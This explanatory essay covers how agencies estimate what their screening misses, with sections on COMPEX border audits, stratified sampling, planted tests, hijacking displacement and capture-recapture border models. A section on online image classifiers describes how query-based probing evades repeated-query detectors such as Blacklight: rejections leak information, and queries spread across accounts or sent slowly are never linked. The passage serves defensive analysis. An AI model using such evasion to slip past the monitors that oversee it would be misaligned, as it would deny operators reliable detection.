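The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) publishes an annual border security report, required by Congress, that also gives the public some idea of the misses. In the 2017 edition, the department said it had no way to estimate undetected major infractions, although CBP was already doing so through COMPEX. Officials said this was probably due to a miscommunication, and the department added the estimates the following year. Dividing the known infractions by the total of known and estimated undetected ones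 gives a rough interception rate, though the two counts may not cover quite the same travellers.

There are no estimates for 2021 or 2022. CBP suspended COMPEX at land ports in March 2020, when the pandemic cut travel, and reduced it at airports. In February 2024 the programme was still suspended while CBP reviewed the method. Officials later told GAO that it would not operate in fiscal year 2026 and that they didn't know when it would resume (GAO, *Department of Homeland Security*, June 2026).

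CBP has therefore lacked its main measure of misses at land ports for most of the time it has been expanding X-ray scanning. Even if COMPEX resumed, it would be hard to tell how much the scanners had helped, because traffic and smuggling methods have also changed since 2020.

### How many searches an audit needs

Congress also requires DHS to estimate how many people enter unlawfully through official ports. GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (2023) reports that DHS thought it highly unlikely it would ever have this figure, partly because the COMPEX sample was too small. COMPEX once ran 640,000 examinations a year, but the precision of the estimate depends mainly on how many violations the audit finds.

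With *k* findings, the margin of error on the number of misses is roughly 2/√*k* of the estimate, so a hundred findings give a margin of about 20 percent. In the worked example, a hundred findings would narrow the range for the interception rate from 8–38 percent to about 14–20 percent, but would require 200,000 searches.

| Cleared vehicles per miss | Findings to expect from 10,000 searches | Searches needed to expect 100 findings |
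|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | 20,000 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 200,000 |
| 20,000 | 0.5 | 2,000,000 |

The last row requires twice as many searches as there are vehicles. If an audit of 10,000 vehicles finds nothing, up to about 300 misses per million cleared vehicles are still plausible. With 100 violations caught, the interception rate could then be anywhere from 25 to 100 percent.

GAO notes that the national compliance rate has effectively no sampling error, because the sample is so large. That is fair for a rate that covers every kind of violation, but not for the rarest and most dangerous kinds. About 104 million passenger vehicles entered the United States by land in fiscal year 2018. If ten of them had carried a terrorist's weapon past the officers, an audit of 456,000 vehicles would have had about a 4 percent chance of finding any of them. Random audits are nearly useless for violations this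 rare, and planted tests are a better choice.

CBP gave a similar reason for leaving commercial trucks out of COMPEX. Violations are less frequent in trucks than in private vehicles, so CBP would have to search more trucks, and each search takes longer.

The interception rate that CBP calculates combines several kinds of major violation, including drug arrests, seizures of prohibited weapons and agricultural violations that lead to a fine. It could rise because officers were finding more prohibited fruit, even if they were missing more drugs. A separate rate for each type of violation would avoid this, but would require enough findings of each type.

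### Searching suspicious cases more often

An agency can get more findings from the same number of searches by dividing the cleared cases into groups, or strata, and searching a larger share of the more suspicious groups. Each finding must then count for the number of cleared cases it represents, which is one divided by its chance of selection.

Suppose 20,000 of the million cleared vehicles scored just below the threshold. The agency audits one in ten of those and one in 125 of the rest.

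| Score | Cleared | Audited | Violations found | Misses each finding represents | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 10 | 400 |
| Lower | 980,000 | 7,840 | 1 | 125 | 125 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 9,840 | 41 | | 525 |

An analyst who forgot the weights would see 41 violations in 9,840 searches and estimate nearly 4,200 misses, eight times too many.

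This reweighting is the standard correction for verification bias, as in the earlier example of the clinic and its biopsies. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published it in 1983. It requires that, within each stratum, whether people are checked is unrelated to whether they are violators. Choosing people at random ensures this, but having an officer pick the most nervous driver in each stratum does not.

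Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Missed Fouls under Selective Review*, show how much an agency loses if reviewers choose which cases to check. After close basketball games, the NBA reviews every foul that the referees called in the final minutes, but only those uncalled incidents that its reviewers consider important. For 223 games, the reviews list 591 correctly called fouls and 170 missed ones, so referees called at most 78 percent (591/761) of the fouls. If the reviewers listed only 60 percent of the missed fouls, the share falls to 68 percent, and if they listed 30 percent, it falls to 51 percent. Nobody can tell from these counts which figure is right, because the chance that a missed foul made the list is unknown. Reviewing a random sample of the remaining incidents would have allowed an estimate.

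How much stratifying helps depends on how the misses scored. If 400 of 500 misses score just below the threshold, the audit in the table is about as precise as a simple random audit of 30,000 vehicles. But adaptive attackers try to score as low as possible. If all 500 misses are in the low-scoring stratum, the stratified audit will find about four of them, while a simple random audit of the same size would find about five.

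That is a small drawback, because the agency still searches mostly low-scoring vehicles. If it audited only the suspicious ones, it would learn nothing about successful evaders. Even in the table, the figure of 125 misses is based on a single finding, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from three to 700.

### When the thorough search misses things too

All these estimates assume that officers find every violation in the vehicles they audit. If they find a share *s*, the agency must divide the estimated number of misses by *s*. In the original example, if officers find half the violations, the five findings represent 1,000 misses instead of 500, and the estimated interception rate drops from 17 to 9 percent.

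DHS acknowledges that COMPEX relies on this assumption, and considers it more realistic for customs checks at airports, where officers search all the baggage, than for screening passengers. Seghetti points out that officers didn't routinely take fingerprints or other biometric data during the audits. COMPEX could find a person hidden in a car, but it wasn't designed to detect someone using another person's documents.

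Officers can also overlook a violation when they search a flagged vehicle. COMPEX doesn't cover flagged vehicles, so the total omits these violations. Suppose that both kinds of search find only half of the violations present. The screen then flagged 200 violations and cleared 1,000. Its miss rate is 1,000/1,200, or 83 percent, the same as the original estimate, because the two errors cancel out. But officers caught only 100 of the 1,200 violations, so the checkpoint's interception rate is 8 percent, half the 17 percent that the audit would give.

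An agency can estimate *s* by planting known items in vehicles about to go through an audit. If officers find 10 of 20 items, the best estimate of *s* is 50 percent, with a range of about 27 to 73 percent. This estimate applies only to the kinds of items and hiding places that the testers thought of.

Random tax audits also miss some of what people hide. The US Internal Revenue Service audits a random sample of tax returns, sampling some groups more heavily than others, and uses the results to estimate unpaid tax and to improve how it selects returns for ordinary audits. Its examiners can spend months on a case and ask for bank records, whereas a border officer has to search a car while the driver waits. The examiners still miss some income, so the agency adjusts its estimates upwards. In 2021 John Guyton, Gabriel Zucman and three other economists used the agency's data to show that random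 audits missed most evasion through offshore accounts and certain kinds of private business. The audits therefore understated evasion by the richest taxpayers, who can best afford to hide income well.

More searches don't help detect concealment that defeats even a thorough search, and such concealment can make screening appear to improve. Suppose that half of the 500 smugglers who get through switch to compartments that the auditors can't find. The estimated number of misses falls from 500 to 250, and the estimated interception rate rises from 17 to 29 percent, although 500 smugglers still get through. A rise in the estimated rate therefore indicates improvement only if the agency has some evidence that *s* has not fallen.

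### The burden on innocent people

In the worked example, officers search 9,995 harmless vehicles to find five violations. At 20 minutes per search, the audit takes over 3,300 hours, and occupants have to wait while their vehicles are searched. Seghetti asks whether it is better to admit one illegal actor or to delay 1,000 lawful travellers. An audit does badly by that comparison because it takes 2,000 searches to find each violation, but its main purpose is to measure the miss rate.

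A simple random audit at least spreads the burden evenly, while sampling suspicious strata more heavily puts more of it on harmless people who resemble violators and may already get searched more often.

US border officers may inspect anybody who enters the country, so a traveller can't refuse an audit. Elsewhere people may be allowed to refuse, as riders were under the draft rules for the New York subway scanners, and violators have the most reason to do so. If four of the five violators in the sample refuse, the audit finds only one violation, and the estimated interception rate rises from 17 to 50 percent. The agency should therefore report refusals. It could count every refusal as a violation to get an upper limit on the misses, but 50 refusals would raise that limit from 100 to 5,100.

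An agency that can't justify 200,000 searches in one year could run 10,000 a year and combine the results, but it would take 20 years to reach 100 findings. The estimate would be an average over those 20 years, during which smugglers would probably have changed their methods several times. When smugglers adapt, a rough estimate for the current year is usually more useful than a long-run average.

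## Watching live data for signs of probing and evasion

An agency can use its screening logs to look for recent changes in smugglers' methods, which an audit that needs 20 years to reach 100 findings would be too slow to detect. The logs grow every day and cost little to analyse, but most of what they contain has more than one explanation.

If a screen catches 900 violations one year and 580 the next, with the same amount of traffic, violators may have been deterred, gone elsewhere or learned to evade the classifier. The table shows what we would expect to see in each case.

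| Why catches fell | Planted tests | Random audits of cleared cases | Other channels | Later harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violators were deterred | Same miss rate as before | Fewer violations found | No increase | Falls |
| Violators moved elsewhere | Same miss rate as before | Fewer violations found | More violations | Continues, but from violations that never went through this screen |
| Violators learned to evade | Same miss rate with old methods, higher with the new one | More violations found, unless the thorough search misses them too | No increase | Continues, from violations that this screen cleared |

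If violators have given up or gone elsewhere and the classifier still misses 10 percent of violations, 580 catches imply about 64 misses. An audit of one in ten cleared cases would find about six of them. If 400 violators have instead learned to evade the classifier, as in the earlier example, the same audit would find about 42 misses.

Planted tests with the old methods give the same result in every row, but they are still worth running because they can rule out the possibility that the machine or the staff have got worse.

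Deterrence and displacement are harder to tell apart, because the evidence lies outside the checkpoint. An attacker whose chance of success has dropped below his deterrence threshold may give up or choose an easier target. An agency that watches only its own lanes would see the same fall in catches either way.

### Metal detectors and hijackings in the 1970s

US airports began screening passengers with metal detectors on 5 January 1973, and other countries followed. Hijackings worldwide had averaged over 16 a quarter, but that average soon fell by almost 11 and stayed down, according to Sandler's *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (2003).

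Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, asked whether terrorists had switched to other kinds of attack. Using quarterly counts from 1968 to 1988, they modeled each type of attack from the recent counts of every type and estimated how much each count shifted when a new policy began. Sandler reports that metal detectors were associated with 14 fewer hijackings a quarter, almost 12 more hostage incidents that didn't involve aircraft, and 7 more assassinations. These changes add up to about five more attacks a quarter, but that total leaves out other types that fell, such as threats.

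An airport's own records would have shown only the fall in hijackings.

The timing makes it hard to credit the metal detectors alone. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, point out that the United States and Cuba agreed on 3 February 1973 to return or prosecute hijackers, and that the FAA required police at passenger checkpoints two days later. They therefore had to treat the metal detectors, the agreement and the police as a single measure. Punishment was also getting harsher. Landes, in *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking*, found that sentences in 1972 to 1974 averaged almost 30 years, and that more than 10 percent of offenders since the third quarter of 1971 had died in the attempt, whereas none had before.

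Dugan and colleagues also analyzed terrorist and non-terrorist hijackings separately. Their estimates imply that the rate of new attempts fell by about 63 percent for non-terrorist hijackings and 47 percent for terrorist ones, but only the non-terrorist fall was statistically significant. The data included just 123 terrorist attempts, and the difference between the two estimates could easily be chance, so these results don't show that terrorists ignored the new measures.

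The small share of hijackings that were terrorist is a bigger problem for the displacement explanation. There were 14 fewer hijackings a quarter, or 56 fewer a year, but Dugan and colleagues classed only 123 of 826 attempts up to 1985 as terrorist. So most of the hijackings that stopped were probably by people who wanted a ransom, a flight to Cuba or something else, and it seems unlikely that many of them took up assassination instead. The two studies used different data and may have defined terrorism differently, so this doesn't refute the explanation, but terrorists changing methods can hardly account for the whole pattern.

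Later reviews also reach cautious conclusions. CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates crime-prevention research, summarises a 2006 review that pooled five studies of airport security. Tighter security was associated with about 6 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds per period, and the combined effect was not significant. Public Safety Canada, a government department, summarises a systematic review that found almost no high-quality evidence on counterterrorism measures in general. *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion* (Hsu and Apel, 2015) used a better comparison, following groups that had attacked aviation before the detectors arrived. It found a mixture of displacement and its opposite, in which other attacks also fall.

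Some hijackers also learned to evade the detectors. The FAA's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (1983) says that in every successful hijacking to Cuba since August 1980, the hijackers threatened to use flammable liquid, which a metal detector can't sense. So deterrence, displacement and evasion may all have followed the same measure. The report also estimates that security prevented 104 hijackings or related crimes in ten years. The FAA based this estimate on a count of suspicious incidents, so the figure leaves out anyone who was deterred and stayed home, and may include people who never meant to hijack anything.

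### Four signals and their innocent causes

Scores that bunch just below the threshold may mean that people are adjusting what they carry. In the earlier example with a threshold of 60, 50 smugglers lowered their scores to exactly 59, because every further point cost money. If 1,300 harmless people score between 41 and 59, about 68 at each score, the 118 people at 59 would stand out clearly. This signal is less useful when violations are rarer. With 100 times as many harmless people and the same 50 smugglers, each score would have over 6,800 people, and the extra 50 would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation.

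A popular laptop that happens to score 59 or honest travellers who have learned to take off a belt that once set off the alarm would produce the same bunch. One way to check is to move the threshold without announcing it. The laptops will still score 59, while evaders who find out about the change will adjust their scores to the new threshold. The absence of a bunch doesn't rule out evasion, because a smuggler who doesn't know the exact threshold will leave a margin.

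*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes a similar method for online image classifiers. The method looks for accounts whose queries often leave the classifier almost undecided between two answers. Lee, Fang and Chang note two weaknesses: an attacker can spread the queries over several accounts, and someone submitting borderline cases is probably already close to one that gets past the classifier.

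Near-identical submissions can come from a prober who changes one detail at a time, or from a fixed security camera that sends almost the same picture every few seconds.

Harmless trial runs are harder to spot, because nothing illegal passes through the screen. According to the FAA, staff at a US checkpoint in November 1982 noticed a man watching the X-ray machine and told him to go through screening or leave. His suitcase contained a battery, wires and other items resembling bomb parts, though the report mentions no explosive. He said he was looking for a toilet and some lockers, and left while the supervisor was calling the police. The FAA counted this among the 104 prevented crimes, but he could have been testing the screening, abandoning a real attack, or behaving oddly with no attack in mind.

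Most trial runs would look like ordinary travel, such as several short trips in one month. Suppose that 10 of a million travellers are on trial runs and all 10 show this pattern, as do 1,000 harmless commuters. Then only about 1 percent of the people who match the pattern are probing. That may be enough to justify including them in an audit, but not treating them as suspects.

Changes in the mix of catches can be more informative than the total. If catches of one kind of weapon collapse while the others hold steady, general deterrence is a less likely explanation, since it should reduce them all. A shift in the mix can also have innocent causes, such as a new rule about what people may carry, the start of the hunting season, a training course that taught officers to recognise one item better, or retraining of the classifier, as in the earlier example where the new version stopped flagging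 knives.

An increase in detections is just as ambiguous. In the second half of 1982, US checkpoints found 26 percent more firearms than the average for the previous eight half-years while screening only 4 percent more people, or about 21 percent more firearms per person screened. Passengers may have carried more firearms, which would leave the true miss rate unchanged, or screeners may have found a larger share of them, which would lower it.

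### Detectors of repeated queries

Online services can automatically search for near-identical submissions. The four detectors that Feng defeated were all vulnerable because rejecting a query or banning an account showed the attacker that the last query had been too similar to an earlier one.

One of the four, Blacklight, had looked especially strong. It compares each query with those from every account, so opening more accounts doesn't help the attacker. It clears its memory about once a day, but its developers calculated that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years. It had also stopped attackers who knew such a detector might be present and altered their queries at random to make them look less alike. That test didn't include attackers who used the detector's responses to adjust.

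An operator who only wants to measure probing could avoid giving this help by logging the match and answering as usual. The prober would then learn nothing about the detector but keep learning about the classifier.

Lee and colleagues found another way to evade Blacklight with little probing, then built a two-stage detector. The first stage looks for similar queries, using secret random choices so that an attacker can't easily predict which parts of an image it will compare. The second checks whether the classifier's confidence follows a trend from one query to the next. A prober chooses each query based on the last answer, so the confidence tends to drift, whereas Lee and colleagues expect no such trend in security-camera images.

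They mixed attack queries with ordinary photographs and camera stills. These are the averages over five attacks on the harder of two image collections.

| Detector | Attack queries detected | Reported false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, recommended settings | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 54% | 0% |
| Lee and colleagues' detector | 100% | 6% |

Most of Blacklight's false alarms at its recommended settings came from the camera stills. Tuning removed them, but Blacklight then missed almost half of the attack queries.

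The 6 percent is hard to interpret, because the paper defines the false positive rate in two ways. In one place it is the share of harmless queries that the detector flags, and in another the share of flagged queries that are harmless. If the detector screened 7,000 harmless queries and 1,000 attack queries and caught every attack, 6 percent would mean 420 false alarms by the first definition and about 64 by the second. The gap would be much wider in a live service, where attacks are rarer. If the 6 percent follows the first definition, a service that receives a million harmless queries a day would have 60,000 false alarms a day to look into.

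In a separate, more encouraging test, the detector flagged none of 300 harmless sequences, which included successive camera stills and noisy copies of a single picture. With that many sequences, the false alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as about 1 percent per sequence.

Lee and colleagues report that their detector also withstands Feng's method. That is a fair test of the first stage, but Feng designed the method for detectors that measure only similarity. Someone who knew about the second stage would also try to disguise the drift in confidence.

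The detector also needs at least 15 similar queries before it checks for a trend, and an attacker who has practised on a copy of the classifier may never send that many. Probing slowly may also work. *Query Provenance Analysis* describes a system that links related queries in a graph to find long-running probing, but the system periodically resets the graph to stay fast, so queries spaced far enough apart might never be linked.

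### Estimating the total from two detectors

All these signals concern people who have left some trace. An agency with two detectors can try to estimate how many violations left none.

Suppose both detectors screen every case, and officers search whatever either one flags. One detector catches 300 violations, the other catches 240, and 200 of these are the same violations. The detector with 300 catches therefore found 200 of the other's 240, or five in six. If it finds five in six of all violations, its 300 catches imply a total of 360. In general,

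estimated total = (catches by one × catches by the other) / catches by both.

Together the detectors caught 300 + 240 − 200 = 340 violations, so the estimate is that only 20 got past both.

Now suppose there were another 400 violations that neither detector could detect. The true total would be 760 and the number missed would be 420, but the counts would still be 300, 240 and 200, and the estimate would still be 360. The agency would report a combined miss rate of about 6 percent when the true rate was 55 percent. It would report the same 6 percent if there were 4,000 such violations, because they don't add to any of the three counts.

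The formula assumes that the detectors make their mistakes independently. Among the 760 violations, one detector catches 39 percent and the other 32 percent. If they were independent, they would both catch about 12 percent, or 95 violations. They both catch 200 because they tend to succeed and fail on the same cases. Under the formula, such a large overlap implies that they have found nearly everything, so the estimate of total violations is too low. The estimate will also be too low if some violations are merely harder than average for both detectors, rather than impossible to catch.

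Detectors with different specialities cause the opposite error, making the estimate too high. If one mostly finds metal and the other mostly finds explosives, few of their catches will overlap. With 20 catches in common instead of 200, the estimate would be 3,600.

Shared weaknesses are the more worrying possibility at a checkpoint. An officer and a piece of software that read the same X-ray image will both miss an item that doesn't show up in it. An officer who can see the software's result isn't a separate detector. Adaptive attackers make the problem worse because they want to get past the whole checkpoint, so they look for whatever every detector misses. A third detector helps only if it can sense some of what the other two can't.

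Planted tests can measure how often the detectors miss the same items, at least for the evasion methods that testers think of. If each detector misses half of the planted items and their misses are independent, about a quarter of the items should get past both. If 45 percent do, the two-detector estimate will be far too low for similar violations.

### Modelling undetected border crossings

The US Department of Homeland Security has used the same idea to estimate how many people cross the southwest border unlawfully between ports of entry. GAO, in its March 2019 review of the department's border statistics, calls it a capture-recapture model. The name comes from ecology, where researchers mark the animals they catch, release them, and count how many in the next catch are marked. In the border model, the two chances of detection are two crossing attempts by the same person.

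GAO's *Border Security Metrics* (2021) explains how the model works. It follows people whom the Border Patrol caught and returned to the border, and who may then try again. If a share *d* of them give up, and agents catch a share *p* of those who try again, then

share caught a second time = (1 − *d*) × *p*.

The department can count the people it catches again, but it can't tell those who gave up from those who got through undetected, because neither group is arrested a second time. It needs a figure for *d* to calculate *p*. Suppose agents catch 273 of 1,000 returned people again. If 61 percent gave up, 390 tried again and agents caught 70 percent of them. If 51 percent gave up, 490 tried again and agents caught 56 percent of them.

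This is a simplified version of the full model, which also covers people who don't fit the pattern. The department tested how its results for fiscal year 2018 would change with the assumed value of *d*.

| Assumed share who give up after being caught | Estimated share of attempts that end in arrest | Estimated successful entries |
|---|---|---|
| 51 percent | 58 percent | 282,000 |
| 61 percent (the department's figure) | 70 percent | 173,000 |
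| 71 percent | 86 percent | 63,000 |

The successful entries include people whom agents saw but didn't catch. All three rows imply roughly the same number of arrests, about 400,000, so we can't tell from the records which row is right. Moving one assumption ten points up or down produces a range of estimates in which the highest is more than four times the lowest.

The model depends on two other important assumptions. The first is that the arrest rate for Mexican adults travelling without children also applies to other people who try to avoid arrest. The second is that agents catch every asylum seeker, family and Cuban national, because these people turn themselves in. When the department varied all three assumptions together by up to five points, the estimate ranged from about 110,000 to 303,000.

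Such assumptions were easier to defend in the 1990s, when about 95 percent of arrests were of Mexican adults whom the government quickly returned to the nearest border. By the time of the GAO review, the calculation used only about 20 percent of arrests. People from Central America often travel by different routes or for different reasons, so there's no strong reason to expect them to be arrested at the same rate.

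The model also shares the weakness of the two-detector estimate, because it uses data only on people whom agents have caught at least once. If some people have such good guides that agents almost never catch them, those people will hardly appear in the data, and the estimated arrest rate will be too high. But people may also learn from their first arrest and do better the second time, which would make the estimated rate too low for first attempts. Varying the three assumptions tests neither possibility directly.

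Ordinary mistakes can affect estimates as much as assumptions do. An error in a contractor's code led the department to underestimate undetected entries for fiscal years 2006 to 2016 by an average of 22 percent. The shortfall for 2006 was about 224,000 people. The department found the error itself and corrected it in the next year's report.

In 2021 the Border Patrol was working with Johns Hopkins University on a replacement that combines a simulation with data from cameras, radar and ground sensors. It should need fewer assumptions about who is crossing, and officials planned to finish checking its estimate of total crossings by the end of fiscal year 2022. But the simulation requires the probability that each type of sensor will detect a person, so someone has to measure the sensors' miss rates first, including for people who know where the sensors are.
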